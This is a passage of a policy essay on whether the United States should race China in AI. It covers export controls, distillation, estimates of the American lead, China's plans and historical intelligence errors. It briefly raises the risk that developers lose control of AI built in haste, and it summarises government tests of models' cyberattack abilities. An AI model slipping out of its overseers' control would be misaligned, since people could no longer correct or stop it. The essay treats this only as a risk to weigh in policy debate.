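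Amodei compares such sales to arming North Korea with nuclear weapons and then boasting that an American company made the missile casings. But his company, Anthropic, also wants the government to promote exports of American AI, as it explained in *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China. The two sides therefore differ mainly over whether China should be among the buyers.

| | Superintelligence first (Aschenbrenner) | The entente (Amodei) | American technology everywhere (Sacks, Nvidia) |
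|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as winning | A lead of a year or more when superintelligence arrives | Democracies strong enough to contain autocracies, in a coalition that others want to join | A world that depends on American chips and software |
| Chips for China | No | No | Yes, within limits |
| Most urgent task | Stop theft from American companies | Tighten chip controls and limit abuses at home | Win customers before Chinese suppliers do |
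| What China gets | A deal after it has lost | Talks on safety while the controls remain | A supply of American chips |

Aschenbrenner and Amodei also disagree about how much the controls can achieve. Amodei calls chips and chipmaking machines the greatest bottleneck. Aschenbrenner praised the controls but thought China could already make good enough chips, though at a higher cost. He expected electricity and construction to limit the largest data centres, and China is very good at both.

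### From a better model to a stronger army

Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that the United States needs competitive AI but thinks Amodei leaves out most of the steps between a model and a military victory. Bauschard (2026) points out in *The Race to What?* that however well a model does on a test, someone still has to design the drone, find the minerals, make the parts, run the factory, train the engineers and get the finished machines to the battlefield. A country with the better model could fail at any of these steps.

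The usual reply is that AI would do the missing work. Amodei imagines a "country" of 100 million AI geniuses, with 10 million each working on military strategy, drone production, weapons research and other tasks. Aschenbrenner expected robots to build more robot factories until the economy grew by tens of percent a year. This could close the gap that Bauschard describes, but only if AI becomes far more capable than it is today and there is enough time to build the first factories.

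Cyberattacks need far less equipment. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and combine them into an attack. With its help, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in the whole of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, China's government could have used it to get deeper into critical American infrastructure. Anthropic sells AI and competes with Chinese companies, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the Firefox result makes the premise plausible for cyber operations, even without robot factories. Anthropic also reports that the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

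The military power a lead brings depends on its length. If AI compresses a century of progress into a decade, each year of lead is worth about ten years of progress at the old pace. A lead of two or three years would then match the coalition's advantage over Iraq. But the Asia Society estimates that the current gap between the two countries' models is two or three months, which would be worth only about two years. Aschenbrenner himself accepts that a country can fall behind in one or two military technologies without upsetting the balance of power. Amodei expects even more from a three-year lead and compares it to Marines from the Second World War fighting medieval swordsmen, though this and the Iraq comparison are analogies rather than measurements.

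Even a very large lead might not be decisive against a country that can threaten to use nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner replied that superintelligence could probably find hidden submarines, sabotage missiles with tiny drones and produce thousands of interceptors for each missile. Amodei is less sure. He thinks AI might defeat the nuclear deterrent in these ways, or take over a country through surveillance and propaganda without giving it a clear moment to retaliate. He concedes that all of this may be infeasible, but considers the stakes too high to count on that. His argument justifies insurance against a Chinese breakthrough, but it doesn't show that an American one would make China's nuclear weapons useless.

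### Whether a lead survives copying

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the belief in a permanent lead the "dominance doctrine". The doctrine holds that once self-improving AI has widened the gap, the leader will build weapons and defences nobody can match and use force or threats to stop every other AI programme. It also assumes that the leader can control its own AI.

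Sceptics have questioned whether self-improvement would open such a gap, but there is now some evidence on the other side. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) reported that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. However, he was describing the whole industry, and faster progress widens a lead only if the leader speeds up more than its pursuers.

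Aschenbrenner thought that China could easily steal American companies' discoveries, which might soon be worth as much as having a data centre 10 or even 100 times bigger. Some people doubt that this would be enough, because large training runs also take practical experience. Aschenbrenner answered that Chinese engineers were already good at large training runs and lacked only the recipe, which someone could explain in an hour-long call. Stealing a model's weights, the numbers it has learned in training, could help China even more, because the weights are in effect the model itself. If China stole the weights of an automated AI researcher, it could start its own cycle of self-improvement and, by taking fewer precautions, overtake the United States.

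Distillation is slower and less complete, but it doesn't require a break-in. Anthropic says that Chinese companies have stayed close to the frontier through distillation, smuggled chips and computers rented abroad. It thinks stopping these practices might give the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months. Kahl and Mitre are more doubtful about the value of being first. They expect that as powerful models become easier to obtain, the winner will be whoever uses them best.

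Theft and distillation threaten different kinds of lead. Distillation works only on a model that outsiders can query, so a company could protect its best system by keeping it for internal use, but it would then give up the customers who matter most to Sacks. Thieves can also steal the weights of unreleased models. Aschenbrenner's version of the argument therefore needs very good security, because without it a faster American programme would mainly produce better models for China to steal.

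### Whether American dominance would be safe

One argument for preferring democracies is that AI could remove a limit on dictators' power. Dictators need police, soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and some of these people refuse. AI could read everyone's messages, identify dissenters and control armed drones, so a ruler would need very few helpers. Amodei puts the Chinese Communist Party first among the threats because China combines strong AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. He points to China's use of AI surveillance against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and says that the Chinese people are the most likely victims. Aschenbrenner adds a reason that doesn't depend on American values being better. He argues that nobody knows which values are right, so he wants societies that can experiment and correct their mistakes. A dictator with a perfectly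 obedient robot army could permanently prevent them from doing so.

Robert Wright, who writes the newsletter Nonzero, doesn't dispute that a Chinese victory would be worrying, but in February 2026 he asked why an American victory wouldn't be worrying too. He wrote that China had not launched a military assault on any sovereign state since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. Over the same period, he counted American violations of the United Nations Charter in Grenada in 1983, Panama in 1989, Serbia in 1999, and Iraq in 2003 and 2020, as well as Trump's attacks on Iran in June 2025 and Venezuela in January 2026. Wright suggested that an alien who knew this record would not obviously expect China to do more damage with unmatched power. The left-wing magazine Current Affairs likewise accuses Amodei of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while handing AI to the "world's most lethal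 military machine".

Advocates of an American lead can make two replies. First, China has been the weaker power for most of this period, so its restraint may be a poor guide to what it would do if nobody could stop it. Aschenbrenner notes that China has crushed Hong Kong's freedoms and threatened to take Taiwan by force. Second, Wright judges governments by how they treat other countries, while Amodei and Aschenbrenner fear above all that a government could make itself impossible to remove. Americans have courts, elections and a free press to help them resist that, while people in China have much weaker means.

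Amodei doubts that those protections will hold without help. They work partly because a government needs many people's cooperation to abuse its power, and AI reduces the number it needs, even in a democracy. He adds that some democracies are already losing their safeguards. He compares armed democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. He would therefore ban mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, and prevent a handful of people from controlling a drone army by themselves. Without such limits, the case for trusting a democracy with overwhelming power weakens as it gains that power.

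Even if neither country dominates, Amodei argues, the world could still be divided into blocs, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, each with a government that its people cannot overthrow. That risk is a good reason to worry about repression in China, but an American lead wouldn't necessarily end it. Aschenbrenner's deal would leave China's rulers in charge at home. Amodei wants the democracies to contain autocracies, limit their abuses of AI and even use intelligence services to weaken them from within.

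Beijing would have reason to fear that plan, and might act before it succeeded. Bauschard cites a warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it thought American companies were nearing AGI. Aschenbrenner saw the same danger, which is one reason for his deal. But he would offer it only once American victory was clear, and China might have acted by then. *Please Don't Win the AI Race*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks Americans to imagine the positions reversed, with China about six months ahead, rumours of far stronger secret models, and Beijing refusing to discuss AI governance. Washington would be very unlikely to trust China's good intentions.

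### What it takes to keep the lead

The claim that the United States can stay ahead depends mostly on chips. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the lead would depend on energy, talent and computing power, and that China was meaningfully behind only in computing power. Anthropic cites a comparison of company plans that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry.

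Current export controls have large gaps. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced chips to China. Chinese companies can also legally rent restricted chips in South-East Asia, because American law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to extend the controls to remote access, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

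Opponents say the controls push China to make its own chips. Anthropic replies that Beijing began spending heavily on chipmaking years before the controls, and that Chinese chipmakers still struggle without foreign equipment. It also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said access to American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect and wouldn't slow China's efforts to become self-sufficient.

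DeepSeek's success in January 2025 also raised doubts about how much chips mattered, because it suggested that a Chinese company could come close to American models at lower cost. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that export controls had become even more important. Anthropic's later paper explains why this could be true. Better methods make each chip more useful, and finding them takes many experiments, which also need chips. So even a company that does well with few chips would benefit from having more.

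The dispute over chip sales is largely about timing. Amodei expects the critical period to fall within the next several years, while China is still short of advanced chips. If he is right, it hardly matters whether export controls help China build a better chip industry for the 2030s and 2040s. But if AI changes the world over several decades, that industry matters a great deal, and the United States may have given up a large market for a temporary advantage.

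Chips are also only one part of national power. Bauschard notes that by available estimates the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China. But according to Aschenbrenner, China added about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has in total. NYU DRI's *The Sovereignty Trap and Other Lessons* summarises a discussion among officials, diplomats, business people and academics. One participant suggested that winning requires innovation, market share and secure supplies of goods such as rare earths and robot parts, and that democracies concentrate too much on innovation.

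Anthropic considers the intelligence of models the most important front, partly because better models attract more users. But it admits that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them cheaply around the world. Which front matters most depends on how capable AI becomes. A model that can design and run factories would eventually make up for a shortage of them, but until then a country with many factories and slightly worse models may be stronger.

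### Holding back alone

The last premise is true of some slowdowns and false of others. A six-month delay to its next model would leave an American company still ahead if its lead were 12 months, but four months behind if its lead were two. Amodei's plan for pacing would therefore let companies in democracies slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese projects. The Indian Express reports that he would also restrict chips and chip-making equipment, protect models better against theft and act against unauthorised distillation. These measures are meant to lengthen the lead and so allow more time for caution.

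Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, rejects even this limited slowdown. Leavy argues that a country can win by reaching superintelligence first or by making the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. Anyone can download and change open-weight models for free, and China already leads in them. People downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. Amodei's plan calls for inspections, tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a dangerous model. Leavy objects that nobody can withdraw a model once anyone can download it, so the plan would keep American companies out of the open-weight market.

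That is a serious drawback for people who share Sacks's idea of winning. Leavy's fear of losing the race to superintelligence is less convincing, because Amodei would slow down only as far as the lead allowed. Even so, the rule is hard to apply, because nobody outside the companies knows exactly how large the lead is, and overestimating it by a few months could mean losing all of it.

The premise also does not settle what would happen if both countries held back. Aschenbrenner considered a safety treaty "fanciful", because either side could break it in secret and gain a decisive advantage within months. In November 2026 Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, ruled out stopping AI development, partly to prevent authoritarian states from building AI first. But he wanted the United States to try to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

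### Enough strength to deter

A person can reject much of this case and still want the United States to have strong AI. If AI adds greatly to a country's power but no lead lasts long, a country gains little by coming first but could still be in danger if it falls years behind. Bauschard concludes that democracies should keep pace with China and have enough technological, economic and military strength to deter an attack. In his view, specific gaps matter far more than which country has the highest-scoring model. An example would be if China could break into American weapons systems and the United States could neither detect the attack nor recover from it.

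Amodei's own account of defence partly supports this more modest aim. He argues that only "comparably powerful" AI can counter an enemy's drones and cyberattacks, and AI can be comparable without being the best in the world. But he still wants a clear lead, because he thinks self-improving AI could upset a balance between rivals.

Deterrence is still expensive, because a country that must not fall far behind needs chips, electricity, engineers, secure laboratories and reliable allies. It also has reason to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military, as the Commerce Department argued in 2022. But it can usually take a few more weeks to test a model, and it does not need to reach superintelligence first. Whether to sell chips to Chinese companies then depends on what the companies will do with them and how easily the army could take the chips.

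If leads do last but no government is safe with that much power, an American victory might be better than a Chinese one and still be a disaster. This possibility is one reason Wright wants talks with China and, in the long run, some international governance of AI.

If the United States can't keep its lead, it will never be in a better position to negotiate than it is now. Aschenbrenner wanted to wait to negotiate until China knew it had lost. If that never happens, the United States will have to bargain later, with less to offer.

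## Whether China is running the same race

The case for staying ahead of China assumes that both countries are racing toward the same goal. That assumption combines four claims: that China competes in AI, that it wants to lead, that it wants to build AGI or superintelligence before the United States, and that it is close enough to succeed. Overwhelming evidence shows that China competes in AI, but that evidence doesn't show that it is racing to build AGI.

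### Competition and the wish to lead

In March 2026, seven of the world's 28 most capable language models came from Chinese developers, according to an index cited by Caixin Global (2026). These developers include giants such as Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, as well as start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). According to Asia Society, these companies compete with each other to survive far more than they cooperate against the United States.

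Chinese AI companies have much less money than their American rivals. Goldman Sachs projected that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle would spend about $764 billion in 2026, largely on AI infrastructure, and that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance would spend about $102 billion. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports these projections and a proportionally wider gap in private AI investment, which in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. Private investment understates China's effort because the state also invests in AI. Amadori and colleagues cite 1 trillion yuan in investment announced by the Bank of China.

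China's leaders have also said that they want to lead, and their 2017 plan set 2030 as the date. On 12 March 2026, the National People's Congress approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030. According to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), the plan promises "extraordinary measures" to help China become a global leader in AI and other technologies. Yet Caixin Global found the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country doing so well. Most of the plan's AI content is about using the technology.

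### What the plans contain and omit

Beijing's most detailed AI policy is the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), usually called AI+. It covers science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation, with proposals ranging from crop breeding to elder care. The State Council wants the adoption rate of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for their users) to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) describes the goal as putting AI into 90% of the economy, which would be a much bigger change.

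In AI+, the State Council also calls for things a country would need to build AGI, such as new model designs, more efficient training, better Chinese chips and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. It wants AI to help in "maintaining and shaping national security". But AI+ does not mention AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer points out.

The Five-Year Plan mentions AGI in less than half a sentence of its 140 pages. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on an online forum, translates the passage as saying the government will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The passage includes no deadline, budget or aim of being first. The Chinese term is also closer to "general-purpose AI", so it may refer to something less dramatic than what Americans call AGI.

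People have drawn different conclusions from this half-sentence. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. Transformer thinks the cautious wording shows that Beijing hasn't committed to any one approach. The forum post suggests that the planners may not understand how important AGI would be. If they don't, they might act very differently once they do.

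### The case that China is pursuing adoption

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that the Chinese Communist Party has long judged a technology by what it can do for the party's economic, political and social goals in five years' time. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which changed the world without any country winning by getting there first.

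Kyle Chan similarly argues in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* that Chinese developers compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products. Alibaba, for example, stores the numbers in its models less precisely, which can halve the memory the models need. Most leading Chinese companies release open-weight models, and downloads of Chinese models on the sharing site Hugging Face have overtaken those of American ones. Chinese companies are also moving quickly with robotaxis, humanoid robots and phones that can order food or book tickets by themselves.

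Chan attributes this approach partly to government policy and partly to a shortage of chips and money. The shortage makes the companies' behaviour harder to interpret, because a company that can't build a giant data centre may still want one.

Beijing's decisions about chips suggest that China is not running the same race. After Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, the Chinese government limited imports to protect its domestic chip industry. Asia Society cites remarks by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, suggesting that Nvidia had not sold any H200s there. A government that expected AGI within a few years, and believed that the winner would dominate, would probably have bought as many as it could. China's leaders seem to care more about not depending on American suppliers in the long run.

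Beijing has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, a step that Transformer considers necessary for a serious state-led attempt at AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project, and that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent. They concluded that there is a race to AGI, but that it is between American companies.

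Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, developed the argument in a paper called "The Most Dangerous Fiction". Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors profit from the story. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls it dangerous because it could come true if China started to believe it. His claim is narrower than the title suggests, since he and Loke accept that the two countries are rivals in AI and will remain so for now.

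### The case that China also wants AGI

According to Transformer, the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, have said openly that they want to build AGI. Their budgets are small by American standards. Zhipu has raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as Zhipu and its rival MiniMax combined. These figures suggest that the Chinese companies are unlikely to build AGI first, though they could still be trying to.

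CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, agrees that China is ahead of the United States in spreading AI through society but says that China "has by no means de-emphasized" its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI. It says China supports several routes to AGI at once, including large language models, AI modelled on the brain, links between brains and computers, and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. Several leading Chinese scientists think the embodied route is the most promising.

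This complicates Chan's argument. Chan takes the robots as evidence that China prefers practical products, but if embodied AI is the way to AGI, a country that fills its factories with learning robots is also working towards AGI. Few people in Washington would recognise this as a race to AGI, because they expect AGI to come from ever larger language models.

China's military plans are clearer. According to Janes, a defence publisher, the Five-Year Plan prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI, unmanned vehicles and networked information. That is strong evidence of military competition, but an army can use AI to guide drones without wanting superintelligence.

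Amadori and colleagues cite a Reuters report that China told leading figures in AI to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns. A government hiding an AGI project might give that advice, but so might one worried about losing commercial secrets.

### The dispute over distillation

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies said distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. They thought the Chinese government probably knew about the practice, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), but that would not mean the government ordered it. PC Gamer reported that China's embassy in Washington had already called a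 similar White House accusation "pure slander".

Distillation can greatly improve a small model. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model. Anthropic found that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

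It is harder to say how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Asia Society replies that researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers, and that most AI companies distil their own models and each other's. Chan also thinks distillation is only part of the explanation, because Chinese companies have published real innovations that American AI leaders recognise. American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that this alone should put China about 13 months behind. It also estimated that distillation closes roughly half of that gap, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

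If that is right, distillation is good evidence that Chinese companies want to stay near the front but weak evidence that they can take the lead. The Hindustan Times article compares them to a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* instead uses the cycling term "drafting", because Chinese companies also benefit from published research, specialised training data and ideas that Americans have already tested. It estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help, rather than six or seven.

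tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, therefore want to know how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. If they held each new model back for six months, Chinese companies would have to wait longer for something to copy. A rival that depends on the leader's progress can't simply carry on at the old speed. But it could still catch up partly through its own research, and nobody has measured how far that would take it.

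Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. If distillation matters as much as the Institute for Progress thinks, Chinese models should fall further behind over the next year. But the Commerce Department has also tightened its rules on renting American chips abroad, so if they do, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible.

### How large the American lead is

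David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months, Trump has put it at one to two years, and the Asia Society estimates two to three months. These estimates differ partly because they measure different things.

The most carefully explained test comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine sets of tasks in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. It chose the sets before seeing the results and included two that were not public, so that no developer could have trained its model on their answers.

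CAISI combined the results with a method that psychologists use for exams. It gives each model a capability, *θ*, and each task a difficulty, *δ*. The chance that the model solves the task is

*σ*(*θ* − *δ*),

where *σ* is a function that turns any number into a probability. A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance, and a more capable model has a better one. CAISI then looked for an American model with a similar capability. The match was OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier, so it put DeepSeek eight months behind. On the tests that DeepSeek had chosen for its own report, V4 looked only about two months behind.

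The choice of tests matters because the leading models now get nearly everything right on some of them. DeepSeek V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 look almost equal on one mathematics test, where they scored 97% and 100%. On a private test of moving software from one programming language to another, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

Small percentage gaps in the news can mislead readers for the same reason. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. A 3% difference in scores could take a few weeks or most of a year to close, depending on how hard the remaining tasks are.

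| Source | Size of the gap | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own tests, as CAISI interpreted them | About 2 months | One model, on tests its developer chose |
| Asia Society | 2–3 months | A general estimate based on "market data" |
| Hindustan Times | 3–6 months | Researchers' estimates in October 2026 |
| 80,000 Hours | 6.5 months | The best models of each country on dozens of tests |
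| CAISI | About 8 months | One model, partly on private tests |
| Sacks | 6–9 months | An official's estimate |
| Trump | 1–2 years | A politician's estimate |

The independent tests support a gap of roughly six to eight months. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found an average gap of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months. Asia Society's estimate is lower than these results, and Trump's is higher. Trump's estimate would be easier to defend if it included unreleased American models.

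A single average also hides large differences between skills. In July 2026, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* tested Moonshot's new model on a simulated attack on a company network. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in a web browser's software, it never gained full control, while the best American models did so 20 times on average. But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, so a model that is well behind can still be dangerous.

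The gap may have grown since the summer. In late November, the best public American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests, so some of the apparent widening may come from the new method. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggested that China's lag could reach nine months as chips became harder to rent and models harder to distil. Zhipu had reportedly delayed new models because it couldn't get enough chips.

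A month's lead matters more when AI advances faster, so American officials may be right that every month matters more than it used to, even if China is no closer to overtaking the United States.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that better measurements will settle the argument. She asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough for the United States to slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks Americans often mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for abilities. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips China lacks. Stories about Chinese researchers going home are also misleading, because 87 of 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019 still did in 2025.

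### How Chinese officials and scholars describe the contest

Chinese officials describe AI differently to different audiences. In AI+, the State Council calls it an "international public good" and supports the United Nations as the main channel for governing it. But *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) reports that after DeepSeek released R1, the state news agency Xinhua celebrated an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China in the lead. Xinhua also claimed that the model had shattered the illusion that chip controls could hold China back. Engineers on the Chinese discussion site Zhihu cheered DeepSeek too, but pointed out that it still depended on Nvidia's software.

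In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, rejects the race framing, arguing that it ignores how much the two countries' AI industries depend on each other, rewards speed over safety and makes each side see the other's precautions as hostile. Xiao would start with modest cooperation, such as joint exercises for AI accidents that one side might mistake for attacks.

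These statements show that the race framing has critics in China and that Chinese state media also use the language of winning. They reveal much less about what Xi Jinping and his advisers believe, because a government would have reason to sound cooperative whether it wanted to cooperate or to slow its rival down.

### What public documents cannot reveal

A Five-Year Plan sets priorities for ministries and provinces. It would not reveal a classified military project, a company's best unreleased model or a decision that China's leaders made last month. The lack of a public AGI target is therefore only weak evidence that no secret one exists. Asia Society notes that even the Chinese government knew little about what DeepSeek was doing before its success in January 2025, so some developments may surprise Beijing as well as Washington.

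China's leaders could also change their minds. Chinese AI companies are largely independent in business matters, but the state can direct them when it thinks important national interests are at stake. It has already pressed some of them to adapt their models to Chinese chips. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe the United States is racing.

Chips limit how quickly China could act. According to the Hindustan Times article, each of America's technology giants has more advanced chips than all of their Chinese competitors combined, so even if Beijing pooled every company's chips in a single AGI project, it would have less computing power than one of those giants. 80,000 Hours expects about two-thirds of China's AI computing power to come from American chips by the end of 2027, and Washington can restrict their supply. China could make up for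 the shortfall only with a much more efficient method, which outsiders might not notice until it worked.

### Earlier misjudgements of rivals

Governments have both overestimated and underestimated their rivals' weapons programmes. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, because German chemists had discovered nuclear fission the previous winter and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. But in 1942, as the Manhattan Project was getting under way, German officials decided they couldn't build a bomb in time to affect the war. German physicists continued with small reactor experiments.

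The Americans learned in November 1944 that Germany was not going to have an atomic bomb, when a team following the Allied armies found German scientists' papers in Strasbourg. The Manhattan Project continued. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined because he feared a German bomb, left when he learned there wouldn't be one, but nearly all of his colleagues stayed. The following August, the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, which had no prospect of building its own during the war.

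American fear of a "missile gap" began when the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957. In 1958, American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 a year or two later. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting about his missile factories, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election. Satellite photographs then showed that the United States was ahead. By September 1961, American analysts had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was probably about four. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

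The Soviet biological weapons programme shows the opposite error, underestimating a rival. The United States gave up its own biological weapons in 1969, and three years later both countries signed a treaty banning them. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found the explanation plausible. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were still running a secret programme.

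In the missile gap, analysts gave too much weight to what the Soviet Union could build. An analyst who assumes that China must be racing because it has good engineers risks making the same mistake. Many people also gave too much weight to Soviet promises about biological weapons, and relying on the Five-Year Plan to reveal everything risks a similar error.

How easily a country can hide a project also depends on what the project needs. Analysts could count missile launchers in satellite images, but they couldn't see what people were growing inside a laboratory. A Chinese AGI project on the American scale would need huge data centres, a lot of electricity and millions of chips, all of which leave traces. A small team with a better training method would be much harder to find. American intelligence agencies can therefore be more confident that China hasn't built a giant AGI project than that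 its researchers haven't found a better training method.

Better intelligence helps only if governments are willing to act on it. Nine months before the Americans used their atomic bomb, they learned that Germany didn't have one, but by then the project no longer depended on the reason for starting it.

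## Whether racing defeats its own purpose

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to AGI would make even the United States less safe, though countries race in the hope of becoming safer. A rival might overtake the United States, the race might provoke a war, or Americans might lose control of the AI they were hurrying to build.

### What supporters of a race assume

Two of these authors, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had already set out the case for racing in *Against racing to AGI* to answer it on its own terms. They define racing as an AI policy that aims above all to reach AGI before anyone else. A racing country avoids rules that would slow its own companies and tries to slow other countries' companies.

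Anyone who recommends racing must believe that AGI is possible soon, that a country with sole control of it will gain a decisive strategic advantage, that the nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that another country is racing or soon will be. None of these assumptions is about democracy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask only what is good for the country that races, so if their argument is sound, it should persuade Beijing as well as Washington.

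Supporters also have reasons to think that hurrying isn't very dangerous. Safety researchers need powerful systems to study and may need their help, so slower AI progress could slow safety research too. And if AGI can cure diseases and make people richer, delaying it would also delay those benefits.

### How the leader could lose

A country that races to build superintelligence can provoke another country into racing too. China's leaders so far seem to have cared more about using AI than about reaching AGI first. If Washington started a crash programme, they would have reason to fear that an American victory would leave them defenceless, and they might also decide that the Americans would never accept mutual restraint. If they then started their own programme, the United States would have turned a competitor with other priorities into one that is also trying to build superintelligence first.

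If China could steal the results of American AI spending, that spending would help both sides. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of security. A company at level five could keep out the best-funded foreign spies, but observers generally put AI companies at level two or three, and no quick fix would get them to four or five. A country may also need a very large lead to dominate its rivals. If AI systems were scored by capability, a country with a system scored at 30 might be able to dominate a country with one at 15, but not a country only slightly behind.

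China's shortage of advanced chips makes this outcome less likely, though a long race would give the country time to build up its own chip industry.

### How a race could lead to war

A country can frighten its rivals long before it finishes building superintelligence. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects enough of the other's weapons to survive a surprise attack and hit back. If AI could find or shoot down those weapons, as Aschenbrenner thinks it probably could, neither side could count on being able to retaliate. A state that expected its rival to have such an AI next year might prefer to attack now, while its own weapons still worked. Rendall and colleagues note that states have started preventive wars out of this kind of fear.

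In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) suggest that a rival might make a limited strike on data centres and chip factories, using cyberattacks or conventional weapons and gambling that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons. They cite a war game in which players who fell behind in a race to build transformative AI regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

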